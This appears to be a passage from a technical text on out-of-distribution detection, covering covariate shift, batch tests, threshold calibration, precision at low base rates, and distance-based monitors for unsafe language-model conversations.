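Rejecting every image under covariate shift loses the benefit of training a classifier on varied colours, lighting and backgrounds. For this reason, Li and colleagues think flagging covariate shift works against generalisation. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) found that detectors often rejected satellite and aerial images of known classes after a covariate shift.

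Most detection research avoids this conflict by targeting only new classes, but Rainey and colleagues object that no classifier yet handles covariate shift reliably. *TrustLoRA* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the system rejects new classes and any shifted images that the classifier gets wrong, but keeps the shifted images it gets right. This is the most useful target, though latent distance alone isn't enough to achieve it.

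The right response to a hue-shifted image depends heavily on the classifier, as results from Lengyel and colleagues show. Suppose a mistake is ten times as bad as having a person check the image, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake exceeds 10%. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 14.7% of hue-shifted images, which makes checking worthwhile. The version trained with colour jitter mislabelled 7.1%, so its answers should be accepted without a check. On Flowers-102, the ordinary network mislabelled 86.6%, and almost any user would want a warning. The images are equally recoloured in each case, so a measure of how unusual they look can't determine whether to check them.

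### One image or a batch

A shift that is too small to detect in one image may be easy to detect in several. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, a 30° colour rotation moved each latent point by 2.6 units, and the detector flagged about 12% of the rotated images. If every image moves by the same vector, averaging the latent points of n independent images leaves the shift at 2.6 units but reduces the random scatter of the average by a factor of √n.

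Multiplying the average point's squared distance from the centre by n restores the original scale. The result again follows a noncentral chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, but the noncentrality is now nλ instead of λ. The threshold stays at 124.3, for a 5% false-alarm rate per batch:

| Images in the batch | Noncentrality | Share of shifted batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 12% |
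| 2 | 13.4 | 24% |
| 4 | 26.8 | 54% |
| 8 | 53.6 | 93% |

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a test of this kind, although its vectors come from a density model instead of an image encoder. The test flags a batch of n inputs when its average vector is too far from the training mean, and the permitted distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

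The gain depends on the images moving in the same direction. If their displacements have unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, and the squared length of the average displacement is about λ/n. This offsets the factor of n, so the detection rate stays near 12% however large the batch is. Colour rotation may well behave like this in a varied collection, since it moves reds and cyans in opposite directions. A shared displacement is more plausible in a collection such as skin photographs, where most of the colours are similar.

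When the directions differ, the detector can add up the individual squared distances instead of averaging the points. In the same example, this catches about 37% of batches of eight images, and reaching 93% requires batches of nearly 50. It works only if the alteration tends to increase each image's distance.

The test is also weaker when a batch mixes shifted and unshifted images. If only a tenth of the images have shifted, the average moves a tenth as far and the noncentrality falls to a hundredth of its value, so the detector needs about 800 images instead of eight. Adding nearly identical images, such as successive video frames, helps little because their random scatter doesn't average out.

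A batch can also have an unusual average for a harmless reason. The example assumed a single cluster, but if each class has its own, a batch with more dogs than usual will have an average closer to the dog cluster. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) combines feature-based and output-based measures to distinguish a change in the mix of classes from a change in the images' appearance. It correctly identified shifts in how the images were acquired 89% of the time on average, with 500 images in most of the collections.

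Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested batches of 10 to 10,000 images in which 10%, 50% or all of the images had shifted. They stress that testing a batch can't show whether any particular image is OOD. They also note that data shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly, and that a large enough batch will reveal shifts too small to matter. Because distance alone doesn't show whether a shift is harmful, they suggest having a person label a few images that look most typical of the shift, then checking the classifier's accuracy on those.

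### Choosing a threshold without knowing the shift

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes two ways to set a threshold. One limits the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, as the usual 95% rule does. The other minimises the combined loss from false alarms and misses, but Bomatter and colleagues point out that a designer can't trade off the two errors without OOD examples.

The number of held-out ID images limits how accurately the designer can set the false-alarm rate. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for a threshold chosen to flag a share q of m held-out inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false-alarm rate is at most

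q + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

With q and δ both at 5%, the bound is 9.3% for 1,000 images and 6.4% for 10,000. It is conservative because it covers every possible threshold at once. For a single threshold set on 1,000 images, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the exact distribution of this error to choose a slightly stricter threshold that keeps the rate below a chosen limit with a chosen probability.

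These guarantees hold only if the ID inputs in use resemble the held-out ones. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate, but the rate averaged 19.4% on new ID data. The new features had different variances from the training features, so re-centring them didn't help. Setting the thresholds on held-out ID test data instead brought the rate to 10.0%.

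Adjusting the threshold to incoming data is also limited, because harmless drift and real outliers can look the same. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, and 50 of them are outliers that are indistinguishable from the most extreme 10% of ID inputs. That extreme group contains 145 inputs, of which 95 are ID and 50 are outliers. But if the ID data has drifted, all 145 could be ID. A detector that must keep its false-alarm rate at 10% in both cases can flag only 100 of them, so it catches at most 69% of the outliers on average. Balachandran proves that no method can beat this limit without labels or further assumptions. A method designed for this problem kept false alarms at 4.2% on average and retained a median of 67% of the detections that an ideal threshold would make.

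Letting a detector learn from its own decisions can make it worse. Balachandran tested detectors that stored the inputs they judged most suspicious as examples of out-of-distribution data. When outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the stored examples were in-distribution, and the AUROC fell by an average of 0.163.

### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of inputs is OOD, the share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, is

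precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags and FPR is the share of ID inputs that it flags.

The idealised detector flagged half of the images rotated by 60°, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 100 images in 10,000 have this rotation, it flags 50 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 ordinary images, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. Even if it flagged all 100, just 17% of its alarms would be correct, because ordinary images far outnumber rotated ones.

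Raising the threshold improves precision but misses more of the rotated images. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the same detector raises about 50 false alarms and catches about 19 rotated images, so 27% of its alarms are correct. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the 31 extra misses cause compared with the time saved on 445 false alarms. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that people who see too many false alarms may also start to ignore the real ones.

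AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the cases were attacks. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that almost nine in ten alerts from a detector of AI-generated images would be false if 1% of images were AI-generated. A user who expects few OOD inputs therefore needs to know the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate, which the usual FPR95 figure doesn't give.

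### Distance in language models

Language models also turn their inputs into feature vectors, and researchers have used distances between these vectors to flag unusual requests. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a variant of the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far harmful prompts lay from ordinary requests for help. The best AUROC was about 0.85 without any harmful examples and 0.94 with ten. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, added Mahalanobis distance to a guard model, a classifier trained to flag unsafe conversations. With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations, this raised the share of unfamiliar kinds of unsafe conversation that were caught from 38.8% to 44.8%. But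 the combined detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, which were unusual but safe. The guard model alone had flagged none of them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance reduced these false alarms to 7.6% and left the detection of unsafe conversations at 44.8%.
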